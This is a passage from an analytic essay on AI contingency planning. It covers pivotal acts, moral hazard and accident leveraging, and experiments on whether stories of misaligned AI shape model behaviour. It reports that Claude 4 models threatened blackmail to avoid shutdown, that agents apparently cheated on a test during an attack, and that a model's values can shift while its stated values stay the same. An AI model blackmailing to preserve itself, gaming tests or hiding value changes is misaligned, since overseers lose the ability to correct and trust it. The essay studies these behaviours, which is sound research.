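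The scientific evidence is weaker than that conclusion might suggest. The FBI had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review its methods. CIDRAP News' *NRC* (2011) reports that the reviewers found that the available science could not, by itself, definitively establish the source of the spores. The Associated Press (2011) reported that they considered the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusions but "not as definitive as stated". They reviewed the science and did not judge how much the rest of the investigation adds.

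If the FBI was right, a man whose job was to protect people from anthrax used the skills and access the job gave him to kill five people. Closer supervision of staff and materials might have stopped him, but secrecy would not have, because he already worked inside. It is much harder to say whether biodefence research does more harm than good, because the deaths have to be weighed against the lives it might save in an epidemic or a larger attack, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that number.

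The closest parallel in AI is the kind of testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because testers have to bring out dangerous behaviour to measure it. Most parts of a contingency plan, such as thresholds, contact lists and rehearsals, don't require this, so this risk is little reason to avoid them.

### When the intention does the damage

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that some plans do harm as soon as an institution intends to carry them out, before anyone acts on them. He had in mind the pivotal act, a single action by which one AI developer would stop all others from building dangerous AI. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* explains that the term is deliberately narrow because people would otherwise be tempted to stretch it to anything that might help.

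Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, makes the best-known case for such an act in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that two years after the leading developer can build an AI capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to do the same. If the leader builds only a weak and safe system, one of the others will soon build a deadly one. The leader therefore has to use its AI to stop them, and an AI powerful enough to do that is dangerous in itself. Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI systems. He says he doesn't advocate this and chose it as a mild overestimate of the power required.

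Critch agreed that the technology could cause human extinction, and that somebody would probably build an unsafe version if the world let every project continue. But he didn't think the leading company had to stop the others by itself. Well before it could do so, it would have surprising abilities to demonstrate to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

Critch also expected the plan to damage the company. The company would need staff willing to break into other firms' systems or destroy their equipment. Such people would get on badly with other institutions and, as the company grew, would start to distrust each other. If they ever controlled a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them. His *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) adds that a chief executive would have reason to fear these employees, who might decide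 that the greater good required turning on their employer.

Other companies would hear about the plan, because staff change jobs and talk. They would fear an attack and take more risks to build powerful AI first. This adds to the danger from the day the company adopts the plan, while any benefit depends on the company doing so first and the plan succeeding.

This is plausible, but Critch offered it as a prediction, and his evidence is personal. In *Intergenerational trauma impeding cooperative existential safety efforts*, he draws on conversations with about 100 people who had worried about AI before it was fashionable, and describes small groups that had developed "a highly adversarial stance". His account is some evidence about attitudes, but weaker evidence about what a company with such a plan would do.

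He still thought humanity should prepare for emergencies by developing ways to disable AI hardware if a system got out of control, so long as AI companies weren't the ones planning to do it. He preferred what he called a pivotal process, in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with a network that would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. He claimed this was safer and more practical to attempt than a single act by a single company, but not that the world would manage it.

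Yudkowsky replied by asking who would run this network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that "it's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". This is a good objection, because a network that can disable computers anywhere is the kind of device Sagan and Ostro worried about, and dividing its construction among several states doesn't make it harmless. Another reader asked how often the network would go off by mistake, and what would happen if the suspected AI was in China or Russia.

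Others thought Critch was too hopeful about governments. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though its risk is easier to understand than AI's and there is much less money to be made from it. He also said that Critch had listed the problems with acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting all the major governments to act together. Wentworth thought acting alone was far more likely to work, even after allowing for how others would react. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act by itself and leaving out the years of intending it. About a year later, Wentworth wrote that he should lose some credit for his comment because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI work, though there was still no ban.

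Another reader pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a bad outcome or less likely to be followed by one. When American regulators held back COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they avoided any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The same reader also made a point close to the general argument for planning, fearing that if people came to see pivotal acts as shameful to discuss, a developer that did need one would rush into it at the last minute, without the years of careful thought it would require.

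The blogger Scott Alexander suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to carry out a pivotal act, but that a well-meaning developer should carry one out if it happened to become able to. This would avoid much of the harm that comes from intending such an act, but the developer would have to improvise the most consequential decision anyone had ever made. Another critic complained that Critch's post would worsen the distrust he described by drawing attention to the people who held these intentions.

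Much of the disagreement depends on how likely disaster is if nobody does anything drastic. The limit on *d* is a fixed fraction of *p*, but the total chance of disaster cannot exceed 100 per cent. Someone who puts that chance at 95 per cent before any planning believes planning can add at most 5 points. If the plan averts 20 per cent of the loss, the limit is 19 points even when the plan is useless against provoked disasters, so the plan is worth having however much danger it adds. For someone who starts from 5 per cent, planning could add up to 95 points, and Critch's worries matter a great deal.

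This makes it dangerous to leave the estimate to one company. A developer that wrongly believed disaster was almost certain could justify nearly any drastic plan, and its rivals would know that. In 2023, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky instead called publicly for immediate multinational agreements to shut down the largest computing clusters, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If states could agree, the decision would be theirs, as Critch had wanted.

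The contingency plans proposed by Gruetzemacher and by Somani and colleagues are also for governments and developers to carry out together, and they deal with a system already out of control. Most of Critch's objections therefore don't apply to them. The exception is a plan that covers AI systems in another country, because the government there can't easily tell preparations to stop a runaway system from preparations to stop the country's whole AI programme.

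## The case for putting the effort into prevention or general resilience

Critch and the other critics worry about what a disaster plan might provoke. Other people would oppose putting much effort into these plans even if they knew the plans were harmless, because they think the effort would do more good elsewhere. Some want to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Others want societies to cope better with shocks of every kind, or want governments to deal with the harm AI is already doing.

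### If nobody could stop a superintelligent AI

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would have goals nobody intended and would kill everyone. They don't claim to know how it would win, but a person playing chess against a strong computer program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. They therefore want an international agreement to stop the research before such a system exists.

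For this disaster, *r*, the share of the loss that a plan would avert, is zero. A plan could still help with smaller accidents, but that would barely reduce the total expected loss. Suppose 90 per cent of the expected loss comes from superintelligence and a plan averts half of the rest. Then *r* is 5 per cent overall, and planning does more harm than good if it raises the chance of disaster by more than about a twentieth.

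Gruetzemacher agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that no response can help once regaining control is impossible. Unlike them, he thinks enough of the danger comes from incidents people could still contain to make planning a response worthwhile.

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give another reason to doubt that responding will be enough. They describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity could ban the research, powerful AI systems could have goals that give them no reason to destroy us, or people could reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason. They call the last of these oversight, and most measures in contingency plans fall under it.

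Cappelen and colleagues object to oversight mainly because small risks accumulate. A human supervisor can miss something and a shutdown switch can fail. If the chance of a fatal failure were 1 in 1,000 each year, humanity would have only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 years. This matters a lot for survival over thousands of years, which is their concern. It matters less for a plan covering the next decade, because the same yearly risk leaves a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years.

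People who favor prevention or general resilience also think good oversight would encourage people to take new risks. As long as AI systems seem safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and the old safeguards may not work on the new systems. This is a form of moral hazard, and there is some evidence about it from other fields.

Even a strategy of prevention alone requires some contingency planning. If governments signed a treaty against building superintelligence, they would need to decide in advance who would respond to the discovery of an illegal computing cluster, and how.

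### Resilience to any shock

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will escape control in the way Yudkowsky and Soares describe. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the economy because businesses and institutions were slow to adopt them. They expect people to have time to notice problems and to keep AI under control by fairly ordinary means.

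They argue that policies built around the worst case can make society more fragile. They mainly object to non-proliferation, which means keeping the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies or governments. If every hospital, bank and power company depends on the same few models, a single flaw can affect them all. Restrictions can also keep useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face had a similar problem in July, when the guardrails on American models hindered its defence.

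Only part of this argument applies to contingency plans. Unlike a contact list, a central mechanism for shutting down data centres concentrates power and creates a single point of failure, because an attacker who took control of it, or an official who misread an alert, could cause a disaster with it.

Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, which has the advantage of not requiring anyone to predict the disaster. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster over some period is 5 per cent, and the chance of an equally bad disaster from another cause is 15 per cent. A general measure that averts 10 per cent of the loss from either disaster is then worth twice as much as a plan that averts 20 per cent of the loss from the AI disaster alone. The plan would be worth more only if the AI disaster were more than three times as bad as the other. General measures such as backing up hospital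 files are also unlikely to provoke anyone, because they don't threaten rival governments.

But general resilience would not have given the officials in RAND Europe's exercise the agreed threshold for a national crisis that they lacked. Somebody has to write that threshold with AI in mind. And if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, backup files would be as useless against it as contingency plans.

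### Harm that AI is already doing

AI systems used to make decisions already reproduce social biases, and people already use AI to produce deepfake pornography and misinformation. Critics who study these harms say that talk of catastrophe distracts from them, and that this suits technology companies. *Nature* made the same complaint in a 2023 editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*: "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

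*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this objection into steps and questions each one. One step is the claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation, according to the paper, is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did attract investment, it wouldn't follow that anyone did less about present harms.

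The best evidence on public attitudes comes from three online experiments with 10,800 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the topic would differ between groups.

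Headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Worry about immediate harms did not fall consistently, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause them rose by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

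The second experiment fits less well, because people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After adjustment for the many hypotheses tested, this result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The third experiment found no such drop, so the one in the second may well have been due to chance.

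These results make it unlikely that readers simply swap one worry for another. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage.

The experiments are weaker evidence about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A voter can worry about both deepfakes and extinction, but an official who spends a month on a loss-of-control plan can't spend that month investigating a biased hiring system. Some measures would serve both purposes. For example, mandatory incident reports, which Somani and colleagues want governments to consider, could cover discrimination as well as escaped agents.

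### Whether a fallback weakens prevention

*Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* (Corner and Pidgeon, 2014) illustrates moral hazard with a shopkeeper who is well insured against theft and so takes less care to lock up at night. An AI company might similarly take less care to prevent a disaster if it expected an emergency plan to limit the damage.

Suppose an AI disaster would cost $400 billion, and safety rules that cost $10 billion would cut its chance from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the rules, the expected loss is $20 billion. With them, the expected loss is $4 billion, which makes $14 billion once the cost of the rules is added, so the government should adopt them.

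Now suppose the government also has a plan that it believes would avert half the damage. The expected total cost falls to $10 billion without the rules and $12 billion with them, so the government drops the rules, and the chance of disaster rises fivefold. If the plan works as well as the government believes, this is still a good decision, because the total cost has fallen from $14 billion to $10 billion. If the plan does nothing, the expected cost is $20 billion, which is $6 billion more than if the government had had no plan and kept the rules.

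So doing less prevention isn't always a mistake, but it is when people overestimate the plan (the problem of false assurance) or when those who cut back on prevention aren't the ones who would suffer. AI companies would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so they have a reason to cut back even when the public would be worse off.

Evidence that protection makes people less careful is mixed. *Navigating the 'moral hazard' argument in synthetic biology's application* cites a study that linked each percentage-point fall in uninsured motorists to a 2 per cent rise in traffic deaths. But there is no evidence that seat-belt laws led to riskier driving. The effect seems to be larger when protection removes a strong reason to be careful, such as the risk of being sued. Most contingency plans are more like seat belts, because they don't pay a company's bills after an accident. A plan that promised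 to compensate victims with public money or shield the developer from lawsuits would be more like insurance.

The closest parallel to disaster planning is probably solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. It would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming, so most of the scientists who study it see it as a supplement to cutting emissions. Opponents fear that people will cut emissions less if they know a fallback exists, and researchers have repeatedly tested whether this is true.

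In 2013, Corner and Pidgeon gave 610 people in the United Kingdom a factsheet about geoengineering that quoted a fictional scientist. In one version he warned that geoengineering would become an excuse not to cut emissions. In another he welcomed it because people could carry on driving and flying, and in a control version he only described the technology. Participants found the warning more convincing than the welcome. But people who were sceptical about climate change, or who valued their own success and status more highly, were more likely to say that geoengineering would reduce their motivation to change their behaviour. This suggests that moral hazard affects some people much more than others, though the experiment recorded only what people said about themselves.

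How researchers describe the fallback also matters. In a 2019 experiment by Raimi and colleagues, a highly optimistic account of geoengineering reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions, but a more moderate account did not. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, found that information about geoengineering increased support for a carbon tax in the United States. People may take climate change more seriously once they learn that scientists are considering something so drastic. However, the study's main analysis adjusted for answers that people gave after reading the information, which can bias this kind of result.

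Another weakness is that people can express support in a survey without giving anything up. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes an experiment that addressed this by letting a representative sample of 2,284 Americans donate money they had earned in the experiment to climate charities and click on links to climate petitions. Participants also answered questions about a carbon tax and their own emissions. Information about geoengineering had no significant effect, and further tests gave evidence against a meaningfully large one. Most other recent experiments have also found little or no average effect.

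The result most relevant to AI plans comes from Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy (2026), who used a game in which everyone benefits if the group cuts emissions, but each player gains by leaving the cuts to others. They varied how well geoengineering worked and how certain its effects were. Players generally cut emissions more when geoengineering was available. But they cut less as it became more effective and more certain, and the players who stood to gain most from it tended to reduce their efforts the most.

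If people treat AI disasters in the same way, early and uncertain plans probably won't weaken prevention, and may draw attention to the danger. The risk of weakening prevention would grow as the plans came to look reliable. A plan that really is reliable would also avert more of the loss, so the worst case would be a plan that ministers trust but that fails.

This comparison is limited because most of these experiments tested members of the public, who do not set emissions policy. Corner and Pidgeon distinguish the effect on individuals from a political effect, in which governments move money and support away from prevention. For AI, the political effect and the behaviour of a handful of companies matter more than the effect on individuals, and none of these experiments measured either.

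### Accidents that might have led to a ban

Resilience could also weaken prevention by changing how people respond to a warning shot. According to the mid-2026 analysis that scored possible warning shots, people may not turn against AI development if the response focuses on resilience. After an AI-assisted pandemic, for example, governments could build better pandemic defences and leave AI companies alone.

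COVID-19 only partly supports this argument. The pandemic caused 15 to 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have still done surprisingly little to stockpile protective equipment, monitor wastewater or clean the air in buildings. Work on resilience therefore can't have used up all the political will, and governments can respond to a disaster by doing very little about either resilience or prevention.

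Cappelen and colleagues extend the argument to safety research. They imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, and nobody feels a need to restrict AI. Some years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned AI research in time.

They conclude that preventing accidents has a hidden downside, because it can lower the chance of a ban on dangerous research. They don't oppose all accident prevention, since a given accident might barely affect that chance and would do harm of its own. But they want people in AI safety to consider "accident leveraging", which means working to make sure that any accident leads to such a ban.

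This argument is troubling, but its conclusion depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose the city has 100,000 people, destroying it would raise the chance of a lasting ban by 1 percentage point, and a ban would cut the chance of human extinction by 10 points. With 8 billion people alive, the accident would save 8 million lives on average, 80 times the number it killed. If it raised the chance of a ban by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 80,000, fewer than it killed, and preventing it would be better even by this reasoning. Nobody can estimate a future accident's effect on world politics precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

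Many people would also reject the calculation regardless of the numbers. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that making serious accidents much more likely is permissible for the sake of a distant goal that may never come about and may not be necessary. They also doubt that doing so would work. After a small accident, companies could blame a technical fault and promise to fix it, and after a very large one it might be too late to act. There might also be no warning shot at all, as others have said.

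Sterri and Skjelbred suggest using unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, labour movements in many countries might demand a ban. This leads them to the strange conclusion that people worried about AI might have to support faster automation for a while, and oppose measures that would soften its effects. They admit that this could also produce authoritarian governments and international tension, and increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

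Cappelen and colleagues replied that they had never proposed causing accidents, or allowing them in the sense that matters morally. They wanted more work on how to turn an accident into effective policy after it happens. They also pointed out that automation has rarely led to permanent bans. The Luddites failed to stop textile machines in England, for example, though New Jersey is an exception and still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. AI also becomes harder to give up as an economy relies on it more.

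Their reply removes most of the ethical objection, but it doesn't fit easily with their original paper. There they wrote that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer holding companies liable after an accident over licensing products before release. They also acknowledged that liability is less likely to prevent accidents. Choosing liability for the sake of accident leveraging is hard to distinguish from allowing accidents.

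Cappelen and colleagues expect an accident to lead to a ban only if it is large enough, clearly caused by AI and hard to avoid by adjusting the system. The July attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to meet the strategy's conditions. AI agents clearly carried it out, but the damage was small and the particular faults behind it were fixable.

A plan for the politics after a warning shot, like the memo's runbook, is a form of accident leveraging, and nobody has to prevent fewer accidents to carry it out. Sterri and Skjelbred note that it is hard to use an accident convincingly if you did nothing to prevent it, so a reputation for trying to prevent accidents would make the runbook more useful.

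### If governments won't agree to a slowdown

Planners can reply to Yudkowsky and Soares that resilience is achievable and a slowdown may not be. Cappelen and colleagues list the obstacles to a ban: people disagree about whether AI could destroy humanity, governments and companies want its benefits, and a country that stops can't be sure its rivals will too. But a country can back up its hospital records or rehearse an emergency on its own, and it keeps the benefit even if every other country carries on as before.

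This is a good argument for working on resilience while negotiations are stuck, but resilience may be less achievable than it sounds. After COVID-19, governments could have bought better protection against pandemics with no treaty and no rival to worry about, and they mostly didn't. The argument also holds only if resilience would help with the disaster in question. If nothing could stop a superintelligent AI, even a 1 per cent chance of an effective treaty would be worth more than resilience measures that were certain to be carried out but averted none of the loss.

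Some work serves both aims. Somani and colleagues want governments to get better at tracking computing resources so that they can detect and contain an out-of-control AI system. Cappelen and colleagues describe monitoring the chips used to train large models as a way to enforce a ban. An official can set up such monitoring without first deciding whether a ban is possible.

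## Whether writing about AI disasters makes AI systems behave worse

Self-fulfilling misalignment is easier to study than most kinds of provoked harm, because researchers can train one language model on stories of badly behaved AI, train another without them, and compare the two. Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, and their results don't fully agree.

### How text becomes behaviour

Developers train a language model in stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict how a text continues, using writing that comes largely from the web. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. By the end of pretraining, it can continue a recipe or a legal contract roughly as a person would. If the text is a conversation with an AI system, the model has to predict what an AI system would say, and it draws on what people have written about AI systems, including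 manuals and news reports but also *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew.

Post-training then makes the model play one character reliably. Developers give it examples of helpful and honest answers and reward it for the answers they prefer. They also increasingly use reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems, where the model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that succeed. Some developers add midtraining, a stage just before post-training that uses a smaller set of carefully chosen text.

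The AI researcher Owain Evans thinks most sophisticated behaviour in current models works through characters of this kind, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with him. He thinks reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, may be an exception.

If models learn their characters from text, stories about treacherous AI could teach them to be treacherous. Alex Turner, who works on AI alignment, made this argument in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. He suggested that a model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals if it is trained to predict a blog post about how powerful AI will probably have bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models and compare remedies on a small scale. A large developer could then apply the best ones.

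One of Turner's readers, Bronson Schoen, doubted that writing about AI was the main cause of bad behavior in AI systems. Researchers had earlier searched for the training documents that most influenced a model's statement that it preferred to keep running. The top result was a script featuring HAL, but the second was a story about a man nearly dead of thirst who encounters a snake. A model can evidently pick up the idea of self-preservation from stories with no AI in them.

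### A controlled test on small models

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the leading commercial systems have. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining.

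There were four main mixtures of training text. One was ordinary text, and another was the same text with nearly everything about AI filtered out. The other two were ordinary text with added documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly in one mixture and well in the other. Other language models wrote these documents as research papers, news articles, science fiction and so on.

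The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, was always one that would help an AI system pursue many different goals. In one question, taken from *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about AI escaping human control, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether the successor will follow the developers' goals or secretly serve the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the added documents described AI systems in similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would spread to other situations.

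Tice and colleagues also trained some versions on the added documents only near the end, either during midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. This table shows the percentage of misaligned choices for each mixture, including the versions trained late on documents about AI behaving badly.

| Training text | Matched questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before post-training | Matched questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
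|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| AI text filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Bad AI added in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Bad AI added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 46 | 39 |

The results before post-training mostly support Turner. Filtering out AI text reduced misaligned choices from 45 to 31 per cent, and adding good examples reduced them to 9 per cent. Adding bad examples throughout training raised them to 51 per cent but made no difference on the textbook questions.

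After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples throughout did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to correct. But bad examples that came late left a lasting increase of about 10 percentage points on both sets of questions. The late versions saw only about a tenth as much such text, so the timing evidently mattered more than the amount.

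A model that guessed would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent are both close to chance. The model trained on ordinary text also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer based on its position. Because Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders, this tendency pulls a score towards 50 per cent, and it may account for part of the gap between 45 and 31. It can't explain the 67 and 74 per cent from late exposure, which are well above chance.

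The filter also removed much more than disaster stories. It flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, including ordinary technical writing about machine learning, so the comparison can't show which kind of text caused the difference. The questions measured which of two options a model picks, which may be quite different from what it does when it has tools and a long task to finish.

### Whether post-training removes the effect

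People often accuse the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, of helping to cause the disaster it describes. The group responded in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, before Tice and colleagues had published their results. Its main argument is that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude, the AI company Anthropic's model, behaves mostly like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be, and not like the Terminator. It also seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most people who write on the internet don't.

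The AI Futures Project also expected developers to spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning, making models less and less like the characters in their pretraining text. The group thinks that practice on hard problems teaches a model to pursue success and treat rules as obstacles. The July attack on Hugging Face fits that explanation better than the idea that models imitate science fiction, since the agents were apparently trying to cheat on a test.

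The AI Futures Project considers a 2025 experiment by Hu and colleagues at Anthropic the clearest example of self-fulfilling misalignment. According to the group, Hu and colleagues trained separate versions of Claude on two sets of fake documents. One set claimed researchers had found that Claude never engaged in reward hacking, and the other claimed they had found that it did so constantly. The version trained on the second set was more likely to cheat on a difficult task. Some of this tendency remained after training that taught only the format of answers. Every kind of post-training that dealt with behaviour reduced it sharply, though a slight increase remained in one condition.

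Tice and colleagues' results support this argument only in part. Post-training more than removed the effect of bad examples spread throughout pretraining, but not the effect of bad examples added late. Their post-training was also simpler than a large developer's. It included no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests, with little about deception or seeking power.

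OpenAI tried a more realistic version, described in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). It took three copies of a model about the size of its o4-mini and trained one on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI, one on the same number about bad AI, and one on neither. It then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, with no safety training.

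On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents mostly had similar effects, and the models given them did at least as well as the one with no extra documents. The bad documents produced better behaviour on a test of concern for human well-being, and the good ones did better on a test of blackmail. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that any text about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behaviour later. If so, a document about AI disasters might do a little good.

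This is the best evidence for the AI Futures Project's argument, but Anthropic's experience with blackmail counts against it. In a fictional scenario, Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Anthropic's post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was that almost all of the safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, so Claude hadn't learned how to behave as an agent with tools. In a dramatic situation, they thought, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AI in stories. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related scenario when the AI in it had a different name.

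A reader of the AI Futures Project's reply had similarly suggested that a model in a situation unlike its post-training will revert to playing characters from its earlier training. Post-training may well have more influence than those characters in the situations it covers. But developers can't fully rehearse an attempted takeover, so stories about takeovers could affect a model's behavior most in that situation.

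Anthropic's public statement went further than its evidence. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives* quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Kutasov and colleagues say only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. They showed that adding better stories reduced the blackmail, but they did not retrain Claude without the bad stories, so they can't be sure the bad stories caused it.

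### Whether one more document matters

The AI Futures Project's second argument is that anything it writes adds very little to the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AI and the millions about good and bad people. Turner agrees. After Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, asked him for a disclaimer, Turner added one that begins "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doubted that self-censorship could ever be large enough to matter among trillions of tokens.

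The amounts in Tice and colleagues' experiment support this. Their late versions showed the lasting increase after training on about 500 million tokens of bad examples, although fewer might have been enough, since most of the change came early in midtraining. RAND's 61-page report on loss of control is probably around 40,000 tokens long, so it would take about 12,500 reports of that length to reach 500 million. The experiment's documents also closely matched the situations in many of its questions, which real reports wouldn't do.

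However, they leave open whether the number of documents needed grows with the size of the training collection. If a fixed number is enough, a small set of documents could still influence a very large model. Timing could also matter, because midtraining uses higher-quality text than pretraining, and a government's published plan may be more likely to be included in midtraining than an anonymous forum post.

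A document about one particular system is probably more concerning than one about AI in general. The AI Futures Project concedes in its footnotes that a model might identify with a scenario that proved eerily accurate, and it cites an expert who worries more about papers that name a specific model.

Anthropic published an experiment in which it gave Claude a fictional story about Claude's own training, involving an invented chicken producer called Jones Foods. An early version of Claude 4 later sometimes referred to Jones Foods as though it were real, according to a passage from Anthropic's report on Claude 4 quoted by one of Turner's readers. The model had learned the story as information about itself. A contingency plan that names a developer's system and describes how it might escape could have the same effect, though nobody has tested one.

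### Cleaning the data or adding better examples

The AI Futures Project's third argument is that if the effect is serious, developers should clean their training data, because nobody can get the whole world to stop discussing AI. Tice and colleagues found that filtering the data helped only slightly. Measured after post-training, it reduced misaligned choices on the matched questions from 35 to 31 per cent. Adding good examples reduced them to 13 per cent, and doing both was not much better.

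Filtering has other drawbacks. Tice and colleagues used a list of banned terms that caught all the stories of hostile AI in their labelled sample, but it also caught a lot of harmless text, and they don't recommend it for commercial models. Another of Turner's readers hoped to use moderately capable AI to help align more capable AI, which would be very hard without information about how alignment fails. Evans says that checking documents one at a time isn't enough, because a model can develop a much broader character from a combination of examples that are each harmless.

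Good examples are more promising. The AI Futures Project pointed out that good prophecies should be able to fulfil themselves if bad ones can, and Anthropic now relies partly on this effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on documents about its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants it to behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Few if any of the stories involved blackmail, yet in one experiment the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has used these techniques, along with other changes, in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

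The success of Anthropic's stories is a little surprising, because fiction had almost no effect in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Their attempts included classic novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion. They suspect that too much of the text was about plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to learn the lesson. Anthropic's stories included more about why the AI acted as it did.

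Anthropic's results may also differ from OpenAI's because the two companies rewarded different things in later reinforcement learning. Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which reinforced what the documents taught. OpenAI rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which did not particularly reinforce the character the model had learned. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that documents can affect what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had previously been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

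This influence is easy to disrupt. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on a fictional job, choosing which ship to send on a trading run. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who followed a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. All then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing just 164 of these examples with ones that favoured profit reduced that figure to 13 per cent.

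That is bad news for anyone relying on good stories, but it applies to bad stories too. A similar number of charter examples cut the profit model's preference for profit from 92 to 46 per cent. More worryingly, the charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had stopped following it, so developers who only asked such a model about its values would not detect the change.

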